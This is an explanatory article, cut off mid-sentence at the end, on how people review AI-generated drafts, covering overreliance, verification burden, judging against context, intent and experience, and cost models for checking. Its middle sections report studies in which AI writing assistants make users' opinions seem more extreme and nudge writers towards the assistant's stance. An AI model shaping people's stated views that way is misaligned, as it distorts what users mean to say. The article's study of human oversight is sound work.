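# Human review of AI-generated content against context, intent and experience

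## What it means to review machine output

Generative AI systems, such as chatbots built on large language models, produce text, code, summaries and analyses on request. A person who uses one at work may let it write the first draft, then read the output (anything a generative model produces for someone to use), decide whether it is good enough, and correct it if it isn't. Translators have long corrected machine drafts, a task they call post-editing. Programmers, lawyers, journalists and office workers now do this too, often without a name for it or time set aside for it.

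### One letter, from request to use

Suppose a manager at a housing association has to tell the tenants of a tower block that the lift will be out of service for repairs. She has the contractor's schedule and asks a chatbot for a one-page letter.

Before she makes any request, she decides whether to let a model draft the letter, write it herself, or telephone certain tenants instead. She judges again as she words the request, because the model can only guess at whatever she leaves out, such as last year's repair overrunning by three weeks. When the draft arrives a few seconds later, she reads it to see whether it is roughly the letter she wanted. She can then check its dates and phone number against the contractor's schedule. After that she accepts the letter, edits it, asks for another or throws it away. If she edits it, she has to reread it, since a new date in the second paragraph may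 contradict an old one in the fourth. A colleague may also have to approve it. Her last chance to judge the letter comes after it has gone out, when tenants ring up and she learns from their questions what it failed to explain.

Several of these points disappear when an agent does the work. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps before a person sees the result. It might look up the schedule, write the letter, pick the recipients and prepare the mailing in a single run, so the manager sees only the finished bundle. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* that longer runs leave people fewer chances to step in. More then depends on the first instructions and the final check.

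### The terms

*Review* is the whole act of judging an output and deciding whether to accept, edit, regenerate or discard it. The manager is reviewing from her first glance at the draft until she decides what to do with it. *Verification* is the narrower task of checking whether an output is correct, as when she looks up the date in the contractor's schedule. The evidence must be independent of the output, so rereading the letter does not count. *Fit* is whether an output, correct or not, serves its purpose and situation. A letter with every date right fits badly if it offers nothing to the wheelchair user on the ninth floor.

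A review can fail in two ways. *Overreliance* is accepting output that is wrong or unsuitable, as when the manager sends out a letter with the wrong week in it. *Underreliance* is rejecting or redoing good output, as when she spends an hour rewriting a letter that was already good enough.

Researchers who study AI advice tend to define over-reliance and under-reliance by correctness alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which counts over-reliance only when a person first reaches the right answer alone and then gives it up for the machine's wrong one. This definition cannot apply to the housing manager, because she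 never wrote a letter of her own. A low rate of over-reliance under the strict definition is therefore weak evidence about how people treat AI drafts.

Rejecting a correct answer and accepting an incorrect one rarely do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) discusses community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, and the patient gets the existing standard of care, but a worker who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. Rejection is the safer mistake only where the fallback is sound. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), by contrast, describes a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, leading to deaths that the diagnosis could have prevented.

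*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, the manager doesn't open the schedule because the letter already has a date in it. Automation bias is a habit, whereas overreliance is a result. The habit can cause no errors for a long time, since the date will often be right. People who accept everything from an accurate system can perform well, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* classes this as compliance because they have not distinguished good advice from bad.

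A *human in the loop* is an arrangement in which a person must examine or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. In September 2023 VG, Norway's largest newspaper, published an AI-written summary saying that someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland. He had only dressed up as a Viking for a photo shoot, and the error came from a single word that the model misread. Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* reports that, to prevent such errors, an editor at the Norwegian newspapers its author works with now reads every summary before publication. An arrangement can meet the definition even if the person reviews the output poorly.

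### Why reviewing differs from making

Writers make many small choices and remember at least some of the doubts behind them. If the manager had written "the work will take ten days" herself, she would know whether she had copied the figure or guessed it. As a reviewer, she has to work that out from a finished sentence, where a guess and a fact look alike. *Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) quotes an engineer's 1984 complaint about a similar problem with circuit-design software. The program lays out the circuit but leaves five wires for the engineer to finish. He does not know why it placed the parts as it did, so he has to rethink the whole problem from the beginning.

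Reconstructing the reasoning behind AI output takes knowledge of the subject. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) makes the economic argument that people who must verify AI output still need the expertise the AI was supposed to replace, and that they spend part, and in some cases all, of the time saved on reconstructing the reasoning and testing the claims.

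The reviewer also does not know whether there is an error to find. A programmer whose program crashes knows that a fault exists, and can tell it has been fixed when the crashing stops. The wrong week in the tenants' letter is a silent defect, an error that no warning or failed test reveals, and the letter reads as smoothly with it as without it.

A review has no natural end. A writer can stop when a letter is complete, but a reviewer who has found two errors cannot tell whether there is a third. Finding nothing for ten minutes may mean that the text is clean or that the search was poor. In practice, reviewers stop because of a deadline, a rule or a loss of patience. Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion containing fabricated citations with a Manhattan bankruptcy court. A Social Europe article reports that opposing counsel caught them after the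 firm's own review had not. Lawyers can look up any single citation, so the firm probably went wrong in deciding what to look up and when to stop, though the article does not give enough detail to be sure.

### The verification burden and its ancestors

In *Repérer les erreurs de l'IA* ("Spotting AI's errors"), Karen Feigh (2026), a professor of aerospace engineering at Georgia Tech, uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy that people spend working out whether an AI answer is accurate and appropriate. She writes that this burden often offsets the gain in productivity. An executive assistant who used AI tools to write itineraries and briefing notes told Feigh that she had found enough problems that she now schedules time to check thoroughly for inaccuracies and bias. Feigh's term is broader than verification in the sense used above because it also covers fit.

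One assistant's diary is an anecdote, but other workers describe the same thing. Social Europe's article on checking cites a poll of more than 2,000 American workers. In the poll, 77 per cent said they review AI-assisted work more carefully than work done by hand, and 57 per cent of managers said they had had to fix or redo work from a colleague who relied too heavily on AI. These figures are self-reported, and nobody timed the work.

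Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described process plants and flight decks where computers had taken over much of the control and people had stayed on to monitor them. She observed that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, yet they leave him every task they cannot think how to automate. He ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for them. Automating the easy parts of his work can also make the difficult parts harder. IKEA's call centres now divide work in much the same way. According to Social Europe, a bot handles nearly three-quarters of the customers who use it, and retrained staff take the calls it could not resolve.

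Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. To do that, he must know what correct behaviour looks like. Where the computer weighs more factors than he can, and faster, he cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge, at some higher level, whether they seem acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, how can he judge which decisions to accept? She called this an impossible task. He also cannot trace back through the computer's decisions to find where he disagrees with it, unless the designers have made it decide by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow.

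She also described what people lose when they stop doing the work. An operator in manual control keeps an up-to-date mental picture of the plant, made up of his own predictions and decisions. This picture takes time to build, so some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. Someone who only monitors has a less detailed picture, and his skills fade with disuse. Her last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

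Bainbridge's argument applies less strongly to a letter about a lift. Her operators might have minutes or seconds, while the housing manager can leave the draft until after lunch, and Bainbridge herself thought people were impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure. The impossible task she describes also arises where someone can specify the decisions completely in advance, which nobody can do for a good letter to tenants, and the manager knows more about her own tenants than the model does. The argument applies much more strongly when people use AI for work that they could not do themselves. A manager who asks for a summary of a structural survey that she cannot read is in almost the same position as Bainbridge's operators.

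Woods's essay examines responsibility through a hypothetical "computer consultant", a program that gathers data through its user and then offers a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to overrule the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its solution. Woods saw this as a double bind. The user can escape it by rejecting everything, perhaps by finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable, or by giving up the decision altogether, because the consequences of wrongly overruling the machine may be too severe. People who refer a problem to a human specialist avoid the bind because they generally hand over authority and responsibility together.

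Woods suggested modeling the task of filtering a machine's solutions with signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the response criterion is how much evidence the person wants before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. Under this model, an order to "be more careful" disappoints because a stricter criterion reduces overreliance but, at the same sensitivity, increases underreliance. To reduce both, the reviewer has to get better at telling good output from bad.

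Woods's user could only accept or reject the machine's output. A chatbot user can also edit a draft or ask for another, but the more she has to review, the less she can do this. If a manager has to approve forty letters before noon, each with her name at the bottom, she is back to accepting or rejecting them.

### From producing to integrating

If checking takes up so much of the work, it may be a mistake to treat it as an addition to the real job. Sarkar (2023), in *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that knowledge work is moving from producing material to what he calls critical integration. As models reduce the human labour of writing a text or making an image towards zero, people put their effort into deciding where to use AI, instructing it, and fitting the result into the rest of the work. The integration is critical because an expert assesses each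 output. Others had compared the process to a sandwich, with human prompting before the machine's part and human editing after it. Sarkar's idea also includes a second loop, in which people step back and ask whether the workflow itself should change. The housing manager does this when she wonders, after the fifth letter about the lift, whether tenants would prefer a text message.

Sarkar offered this interpretation in a position paper, based on a few studies of creative work and programming. Later writers have largely adopted it, and *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) refers to multiple studies that describe a shift from production to supervision. Kewenig and colleagues are more cautious, citing a large field experiment in which knowledge workers saved time with no detectable change in the mix of their tasks. They limit Sarkar's description to cases where the model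 produces a whole piece of work. That limit seems right, because someone who accepts the end of a sentence from an autocomplete tool is still writing.

Critical integration involves more than finding errors, because a correct output can still be unsuitable. In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a document summary with no factual errors. A reader still has to ask what it highlights and omits, whether its tone suits the rest of the document, and whether the intended audience will understand it. They expect factual errors to become rarer as models improve, but these questions to remain.

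Some outputs are hard to judge as simply correct or incorrect. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) describes a professor of American history who asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The chatbot gave a balanced sentence about a complex figure who championed democracy and owned slaves. But the professor's course challenged the practice of telling history through great men, so checking the sentence against an encyclopedia would not have shown whether it was useful for the course. Woods had noticed a related failing in human advisers, who often solved a problem close to the one their client had.

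To recognise the nearby problem for what it is, the reviewer has to supply the context, intent and experience that the model lacks. *Context* is the facts about the situation, people and history that the model did not receive or did not use, such as last year's three-week overrun. *Intent* is what the person wants the output to achieve, including anything they left out of the instruction. For example, the manager wants tenants to believe the new date but never typed that. *Experience* is practical knowledge of how this kind of work succeeds and fails. The manager may know, for instance, that a letter with the phone number on the second page brings a queue to the front desk.

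## Judging output against context, intent and experience

Each of these three standards can expose a fault that the other two miss. The following example is invented. The owner of a joinery workshop is making a counter for a new café, and it is going to be late. He types into a chatbot: "Tell Ms Hall her counter will be late because we're still waiting for the stone worktop, which is due on 11 June. Apologise, give her a new fitting date and make sure she doesn't feel let down." The chatbot produces this email:

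> Dear Ms Hall,
>
> I am sorry, but your counter will not be ready on 5 June because our stone supplier has had a delay. The worktop will arrive on 11 June and we will fit the counter on 15 June. If the new date does not suit you, we will gladly refund your deposit in full. Thank you for your patience.

The email reads well and does everything he asked, but he shouldn't send it. He told Ms Hall on the phone the day before that his own workshop had measured the first worktop wrongly and had to order another, so she will think he is trying to blame someone else. He also does not want to offer a refund. And the supplier has never delivered to him on the promised date. Looking up the date would not reveal this problem, because 11 June is the date on the supplier's order confirmation.

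### Context

The phone call is context. It left no written record, so no model could have used it. Other facts exist in writing but never reach the model. For example, the joiner's contract with Ms Hall may have a clause about late completion, but he didn't attach it. Models also sometimes fail to use facts they did receive. If he had pasted in a month of emails, including one in which Ms Hall asked him to copy in her builder, the draft might still have left the builder out. He could easily have overlooked this, because he would have remembered supplying the email and assumed the draft took account of it.

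If he never gave the AI the missing fact, he can add it and ask for another draft. If he did, the AI may omit it again, and he will probably save time by typing the sentence himself.

In most faults of context, the output contradicts something its reader already knows or omits something the reader needs. It helps to ask, "What has happened that isn't in my request?" The same question works for an analysis. Sarkar and colleagues say that spreadsheet expertise includes knowing where the data came from, what it is for and what its limits are. A shop manager who knows that the shop closed for two weeks in March will not accept a summary that attributes the month's low sales to weak demand, even if every figure in it is right.

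### Intent

The refund offer doesn't match the joiner's intent. He asked the chatbot to make sure Ms Hall didn't feel let down, and offering her money back is a reasonable way to do that. But he wants to keep the order, because he can't sell a worktop of that size to anyone else. He left that out of his prompt because it seemed too obvious to mention.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, distinguishes three situations that can look alike on the screen. A person may have made a decision but failed to communicate it, as with the refund, left a detail open, as the joiner did with the fitting date, or not yet formed a settled preference, such as whether to offer Ms Hall a discount. According to the review, current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from firm intentions. A draft can therefore turn an open matter into a commitment,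 since "We will fit the counter on 15 June" looks the same whether the joiner chose that day or the model filled it in.

To find such faults, the joiner can ask, "Will I be pleased if Ms Hall does exactly what this email invites her to do, such as take the refund?"

Some changes to a person's meaning are harder to see. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political propositions each. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement, listed reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then wrote its own paragraph from one of these, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63 per cent of cases. Readers who did not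 know which version they were reading judged the writers of the AI versions to be 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said that they did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme.

A shift of 4.5 points is small, and people can't easily tell from their own text how extreme they will seem to strangers. A second reader is more likely to notice. When tone or stance matters, a reviewer can ask a colleague what the writer seems to want before explaining the actual intent.

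### Experience

The joiner distrusts the 11 June date because of his experience with the supplier. He could have included the supplier's record in his request, but people rarely write such things down, and often remember them only when they see a plan that leaves them out.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) compared what experienced people and others look for in a chatbot's answers. They asked five dietitians and five maths teachers to write criteria for good answers to a set of requests that a chatbot might receive, before seeing any answers. They gave the same task to ten lay people, who had used a dietitian or a tutor, and to five language models. The dietitians' criteria went well beyond the requests. For a question about breakfast cereal, they set minimum amounts of protein and fibre and a limit on added sugar. They also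 wanted the chatbot to ask about the person's dietary history and state of mind, since a technically correct recommendation can fail if it ignores them. The lay people paid more attention to cost, layout and plain language. The models' criteria mostly restated the request.

After everyone had seen some answers, a few of the models' criteria contradicted those of the experts. One model's criterion called for an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly foods raise blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, so that the pupil would do that step before seeing another, but a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the steps that followed. Someone who had never taught might well prefer the fuller answer. The study used models from 2024 with deliberately simple instructions. Newer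 models with better instructions might produce more expert criteria, but they would still lack information about this particular joiner's supplier.

Faults of experience are plans and claims that look sound but tend to fail in practice. A reviewer can find them by asking, "How has this kind of thing gone wrong before?" *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, suggests building a personal checklist from similar questions about how such work usually goes wrong, including mistakes the person caught late, and what they would be most embarrassed to get wrong.

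A reviewer who is new to the work may be unable to judge the output. Anthropic interviewed 129 people taking its courses, and 62 of them named something that made Claude's work hard to judge. The most common barrier was lack of subject expertise, though the researchers had expected it to be lack of time. The participants were volunteers and mostly experienced users, so the ranking may not hold for everyone. A reviewer without that expertise needs to ask someone who has done the work before.

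### Writing the standard down before reading

The joiner is more likely to notice all three faults if he decides what the email has to do before he sees it. He can do this in four steps:

1. Before reading the output, write down its purpose, its reader, the constraints, and the two or three things that must not be wrong.
2. Read the output against that note and mark every conflict.
3. Go through the note item by item and find the place in the output that deals with each one. Anything without a place is missing.
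4. Ask the three questions about past events, the reader's likely response and earlier failures. Add anything new to the note.

For an email, the note can be short. The joiner might write: "Keep the order. Ms Hall knows we measured it wrong. No money back. Must be right: the reason, the date she plans around, anything that costs us." He can see immediately that the draft's explanation and refund offer conflict with this note. Writing "the date she plans around" may remind him of the supplier's record of late deliveries, and if it doesn't, the question about earlier failures should. At the third step, he finds that the draft doesn't mention the phone call. His corrected version might read: "As I said on the phone, we measured the first worktop wrongly. The new one is due on 11 June, but this supplier often runs late, so please plan for the week of 22 June. I'll ring you when it arrives."

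The third step is separate because omissions are harder to notice than errors. A reader can see a wrong date on the page, but the text can still read smoothly when a sentence is missing. Participants in Anthropic's interviews reported slightly less confidence in judging whether work was complete (3.5 out of 5) than in judging whether it was correct (3.7).

People who start from the output may judge it by whatever it happens to contain. In a study described in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators scored language model answers over three rounds. They rated dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and merged their separate criteria into a few overall impressions. Sarkar and colleagues argue that people tend to look for a solution that meets a minimum standard rather than the best one, so they will probably accept an output with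 no obvious errors.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts set their criteria before seeing any output, but they had not tested whether this leads to better reviews. The political writing experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does. Its writers had rated, listed and written out their own opinions before they saw the AI version, and they still left most of the AI paragraphs unchanged. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, those warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme edited no more often than those who saw no warning. Nobody asked the writers to compare the two versions point by point, so the experiment did not test the procedure above. It does suggest that having a standard, even a written one, achieves little unless the reviewer checks the output against it.

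### How often people look for missing context

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, February 2026) offers some evidence about ordinary practice. Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January, each with several exchanges between a user and Claude. Software built on Claude recorded whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use of AI. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool.

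People making artifacts gave more direction. They were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5), give examples (13.4) and refine the result over several rounds (9.7). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1).

One explanation is that people treat artifacts as finished because they look finished. Anthropic gives two others. Factual precision may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, than in writing a legal analysis. Or people may be checking the work where Anthropic cannot see it, by running the code, testing the app or showing the draft to a colleague. This is plausible, since 51 per cent of participants in the later interviews described comparing Claude's output with something outside the conversation. A fourth possibility, which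 Anthropic does not list, is that people who explained their goal more fully at the start left out less context, and so had less to point out later.

The index's findings are correlations, so they cannot show which of these explanations is right. The data also cover only one company's product for one week, come from users who were probably early adopters, and leave out any checking people did in their heads. The differences of three to five points are therefore weak evidence that people review artifacts less carefully.

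The index also shows why the number of revision rounds is a poor guide to how closely someone reviews. Across the whole sample, conversations in which people refined the output were four times as likely as other conversations to include a remark about missing context. But longer conversations offer more chances to make such a remark, and people making artifacts refined their output more often but mentioned missing context less often. Someone can, for example, ask for six changes to an email's layout without noticing that the email contradicts a phone call.

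### Finding out what one wants by seeing drafts

A note written in advance will rarely be complete, because people work out part of what they want by looking at attempts. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models this formally. At each point in a conversation, the user can state some requirements, and would recognise other, more specific ones that he hasn't yet thought of. He becomes able to state one of these only when a response touches on it and he recognises it. Someone who knows he wants a story about a pet, but hasn't realised that he wants a cat, can only ask for a different pet. Asking him "What type of pet?" doesn't help because he can't answer yet. The model is an assumption for designing AI systems, based on earlier research into design and writing. It doesn't measure how often people are in this position.

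People who used an AI email-writing tool in *PersonaMail* (2026) described something similar. Some felt that a passage was awkward but didn't know how to change it, and one said they first had to work out what they intended. Seeing several versions side by side helped participants choose. For long tasks, *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that an AI system produce rough drafts first, so that people can check its direction before it does the full work. Alternatives may also stop people from fixing on the first version they see, though this is a design proposal and not a test result.

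If the joiner can't decide whether to offer Ms Hall a discount, he could ask for one email with a discount and one without, and see which he would rather send. He still needs the note because he already knows he won't give a refund, and two drafts offering one would only confuse the matter.

### Criteria that change during review

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early account of changing standards. The researchers watched nine people who build products with language models use a tool for evaluating outputs. Participants judged how well a model had picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. They chose criteria, graded outputs as good or bad, and could then revise the criteria.

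The participants' criteria changed in two ways, which the researchers called *criteria drift*. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any output that included a word that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the words be proper nouns. Another began to wonder whether a name taken from a hashtag should count, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

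Shankar and colleagues concluded that people cannot fully determine their criteria before they judge outputs. The study was small, and the researchers supplied the task because the participants' own data might be confidential. People judging somebody else's task have few settled standards. A joiner who has written to customers for twenty years should have more, and they may change less as he judges outputs.

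In a later test by Szymanski and colleagues, participants wrote criteria from the request alone, then read three outputs and could revise or add to their criteria. Some new criteria responded to errors and gaps. For example, one dietitian added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling after an output recommended them. Others simply matched what the outputs already contained. The experts had at first concentrated on clinical or teaching content, but after reading outputs with bullet points and an encouraging tone, some began to require these features. After one output opened by telling the user that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to give that verdict straight away.

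The researchers asked how much of this was a real change of standard and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs, but their study could not separate the two. It had no comparison group that wrote criteria twice without seeing outputs, so some of the additions may have come from having more time to think.

Reviewers' judgements also vary when their standards stay the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant, but individual ratings moved much more. The reliability score was about 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the two ratings, and one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded noise. Yet the weight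 that the researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable. Despite the paper's title, these results fit inconsistent scoring better than a steady drift in standards, so a reviewer may change his opinion of a draft without having learned anything new.

### When the draft persuades its reader

Seeing an output can also replace a person's own ideas before those ideas have fully formed. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people writing short posts about whether social media is good for society. Whenever the writers paused, an AI assistant suggested text that the researchers had set to be either favourable to social media or critical of it. In 19 interviews, participants described their attention moving from "What do I think about this?" to "Do I agree with this suggestion?" One had planned to write mostly about the benefits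 but accepted several critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong."

The researchers also analysed 1,291 writing sessions. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. When a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the post were about four times as high, and the odds that it appeared in the text the writer had typed were 1.65 times as high. Part of this link may run the other way, since the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already begun to write, but it is harder to explain the difference between the two groups that way. Even so, the people interviewed generally felt in control because they could reject or change anything. The assistant used an older model and offered suggestions in mid-sentence, so a complete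 draft from a current model may have a larger or smaller effect.

Checking that a draft isn't wrong is a much weaker standard than checking that it says what you want. The joiner could agree with every word of a polite refund offer as a general statement about good customer service and still not want to make the offer.

When a draft leads a reviewer to change a standard, the change is learning if the reviewer can give a reason for it that comes from the situation, the reader or the purpose. Suppose the joiner sees "we will fit the counter on 15 June" and realises that the email also needs a time, because Ms Hall has to be there to unlock the café. The draft prompted the thought, but the reason lies in Ms Hall's circumstances, and he would require a time in any other draft too. If he rereads the refund offer and keeps it because it sounds generous, his standard has changed only because of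 the draft. He can test this by asking whether he would have missed the offer in a draft without it. If not, he has no reason of his own for keeping it.

Some cases are less clear. Asking for mostly proper nouns instead of only proper nouns is learning if the list's users can tolerate a few stray words, but persuasion if the only reason is that the model keeps including them. The dietitians' bullet points could likewise reflect a discovery about what patients find easy to read, or just a habit picked up from the outputs.

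People can usually find a reason for something they have already accepted, so the test works better in writing. The reviewer keeps the original note and writes each change beside it with the reason. The reviewer then applies the new standard to earlier drafts, as several of Shankar's participants did when they went back to change their grades. A relaxed requirement deserves more suspicion than an added one, because relaxing it also saves the reviewer work.

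## Deciding what to check and how thoroughly

A reviewer who has written down what must be right still has to decide how much of it to check. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts. The brief takes 90 minutes to write without AI. One analyst compares the draft with the accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. Whether the extra 28 minutes were worthwhile depends on how much harm the two wrong figures would have done later.

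### When a check pays for itself

A simple version of Lijo's model needs four quantities:

- *c* is the cost of the check, in minutes.
- *L* is the loss if an error escapes, beyond what it would cost to correct it now.
- *q* is the probability that the draft contains an error.
- *d* is the probability that the check finds an error that is there.

Without a check, the average loss per draft is q × L. The check prevents a share d of that loss, so it is worth doing when q × d × L is greater than c, or equivalently, when q is greater than c / (d × L).

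In an experiment described below, Lijo estimated that checking a brief containing nine figures would take three minutes per figure, or 27 minutes in all, and that an escaped error would waste ten hours, or 600 minutes. If the check is perfect, it is worth doing when the chance of an error is above 27 / 600, or 4.5 per cent. If it finds only 80 per cent of errors, that threshold rises to 27 / 480, or about 5.6 per cent. A weaker check is therefore worth doing less often, even though it leaves more errors behind.

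The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a wrong figure takes an hour to sort out, the same perfect check saves time only when more than 45 per cent of drafts are wrong, but if it takes a hundred hours, the threshold falls to 0.45 per cent.

Reviewers rarely know these numbers, but a rough guess is often enough. Someone who can confirm a bank account number in one minute, and would need a thousand minutes to recover a misdirected payment, should check it unless the chance of an error is below one in a thousand.

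The hardest quantity to guess is usually d. For example, programmers often check a table of results by eye. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites one study that reported this as a successful check and another that found it made people overconfident in incorrect results. A glance may take only ten seconds, but it does harm if it misses most of the errors and the reviewer then treats the table as checked.

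People also tend to underestimate L when somebody else will bear the loss. An analyst whose manager praises fast work, and who never hears from the client, has little reason to count the client's ten hours. Because the rule uses averages, it gives a rare disaster the same weight as a series of small nuisances with the same total loss. If an error could injure someone or close a business, checking makes sense even well below the threshold.

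### Checking part of a draft

The same rule applies to each part of a draft. Suppose a woman organising a one-day conference has to check an AI-drafted programme. The numbers in this table are invented, and for simplicity each check is assumed to be perfect.

| Part of the programme | Chance of an error | Loss if it escapes | Average loss | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue address | 1% | 1,200 min | 12 min | 1 min |
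| Lunch numbers | 10% | 180 min | 18 min | 3 min |
| Speakers' job titles | 5% | 60 min | 3 min | 10 min |
| History of the building | 20% | 10 min | 2 min | 15 min |

If she checks nothing, she loses an average of 35 minutes to errors. Checking everything takes 29 minutes. Checking only the address and the lunch numbers takes four minutes and leaves an average loss of five, for a total of nine. Checking the address saves the most time per minute spent, even though the address is the part least likely to be wrong. The history is the part most likely to be wrong, but it isn't worth checking, and she could delete it instead.

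She should start with the checks that save the most per minute and be ready to change her mind. If the lunch numbers turn out to come from last year's programme, other parts may too, and her 5 per cent estimate for the job titles would be much too low.

Lijo's experiment shows how much a partial check can catch, though its reviewers were AI systems, so it isn't direct evidence about people. Each reviewer, a separate session of Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a brief on three companies and could look up lines in their published accounts. In one part of the experiment, Lijo planted one wrong figure in every brief and fixed the number of lookups. The reviewers caught 32 per cent of the errors with one lookup, 48 per cent with three, and all of them with nine, which covered every figure.

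At the prices above, those catch rates give the following average costs per draft, counting both the checking and the errors that escape:

| Share of drafts with an error | No check | One lookup | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 min | 7 min | 27 min |
| 2% | 12 min | 11 min | 27 min |
| 5% | 30 min | 23 min | 27 min |
| 10% | 60 min | 44 min | 27 min |

One lookup is the cheapest choice when between about 1.6 and 5.9 per cent of drafts contain an error. Checking nothing is better below that range, and checking everything is better above it. The range is this wide because the reviewers chose their lookups well, finding the wrong line about twice as often as random lookups would have. With random lookups, the range would shrink to between about 3.3 and 4.7 per cent, and the saving would be tiny. These estimates are based on 25 drafts for each number of lookups, so the exact limits are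 uncertain.

When Lijo told reviewers the true error rate and let them choose how much to check, they looked up either none or all nine of the figures in 96 per cent of reviews. They mostly switched between the two near the 4.5 per cent threshold, and so missed the small saving from a partial check.

### When to stop looking

Many drafts, such as long arguments, can't be split into a list of items to check the way nine figures can, and a reviewer looking for a flaw tends to find less with each extra minute. Lijo models this with a formula from wartime search theory, in which the chance of still having missed an error after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer has a 63 per cent chance of finding the error within five minutes, 86 per cent within ten and 95 per cent within fifteen.

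The reviewer should stop when another minute of looking would save less than a minute of later trouble. In this model, that happens when the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer has missed falls to κ / L, where L is the extra time an error takes if it escapes review. If an error takes ten minutes to repair now and 600 if it escapes, L is 590 minutes, and with κ at five minutes the stopping point is about 0.85 per cent.

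If a new AI model makes errors in 1 per cent of drafts, where the old one made them in 10 per cent, a reviewer who adjusts sensibly will spend about 11.5 minutes less on each draft. The reviewer will still stop checking when the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85 per cent, so just as many errors will reach the reader. Better drafts make the work faster, but it becomes more accurate only if checking takes less effort, the reviewer takes the stakes more seriously, or the model's error rate falls below 0.85 per cent.

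Lijo has not tested this prediction on people, and the exact result depends on the shape of the search formula. The prediction also doesn't apply when a reviewer can finish the search, as with the nine figures.

### What a clean record proves

Applying the rule requires a value for q, and most people base theirs on how the model has done so far. But a run of good drafts supports a much weaker conclusion than it seems to.

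If a share q of drafts contain an error, the chance that n drafts in a row are all clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for q gives the upper limit on the error rate after n clean drafts, at 95 per cent confidence. The limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, n clean drafts in a row would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

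After ten clean drafts, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 26 per cent (3/n is less accurate for such small numbers), and after a hundred, about 3 per cent. In Lijo's experiment, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs without making any errors of its own, so its error rate could be as high as about 2.1 per cent. That is below the 4.5 per cent threshold, so under those assumptions a reviewer could stop checking such briefs. About 67 clean briefs would have been enough, but if an escaped error wasted a hundred hours, the reviewer would need nearly 700.

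The true rate may be far lower than the bound. But the bound itself holds only under conditions that everyday experience seldom meets:

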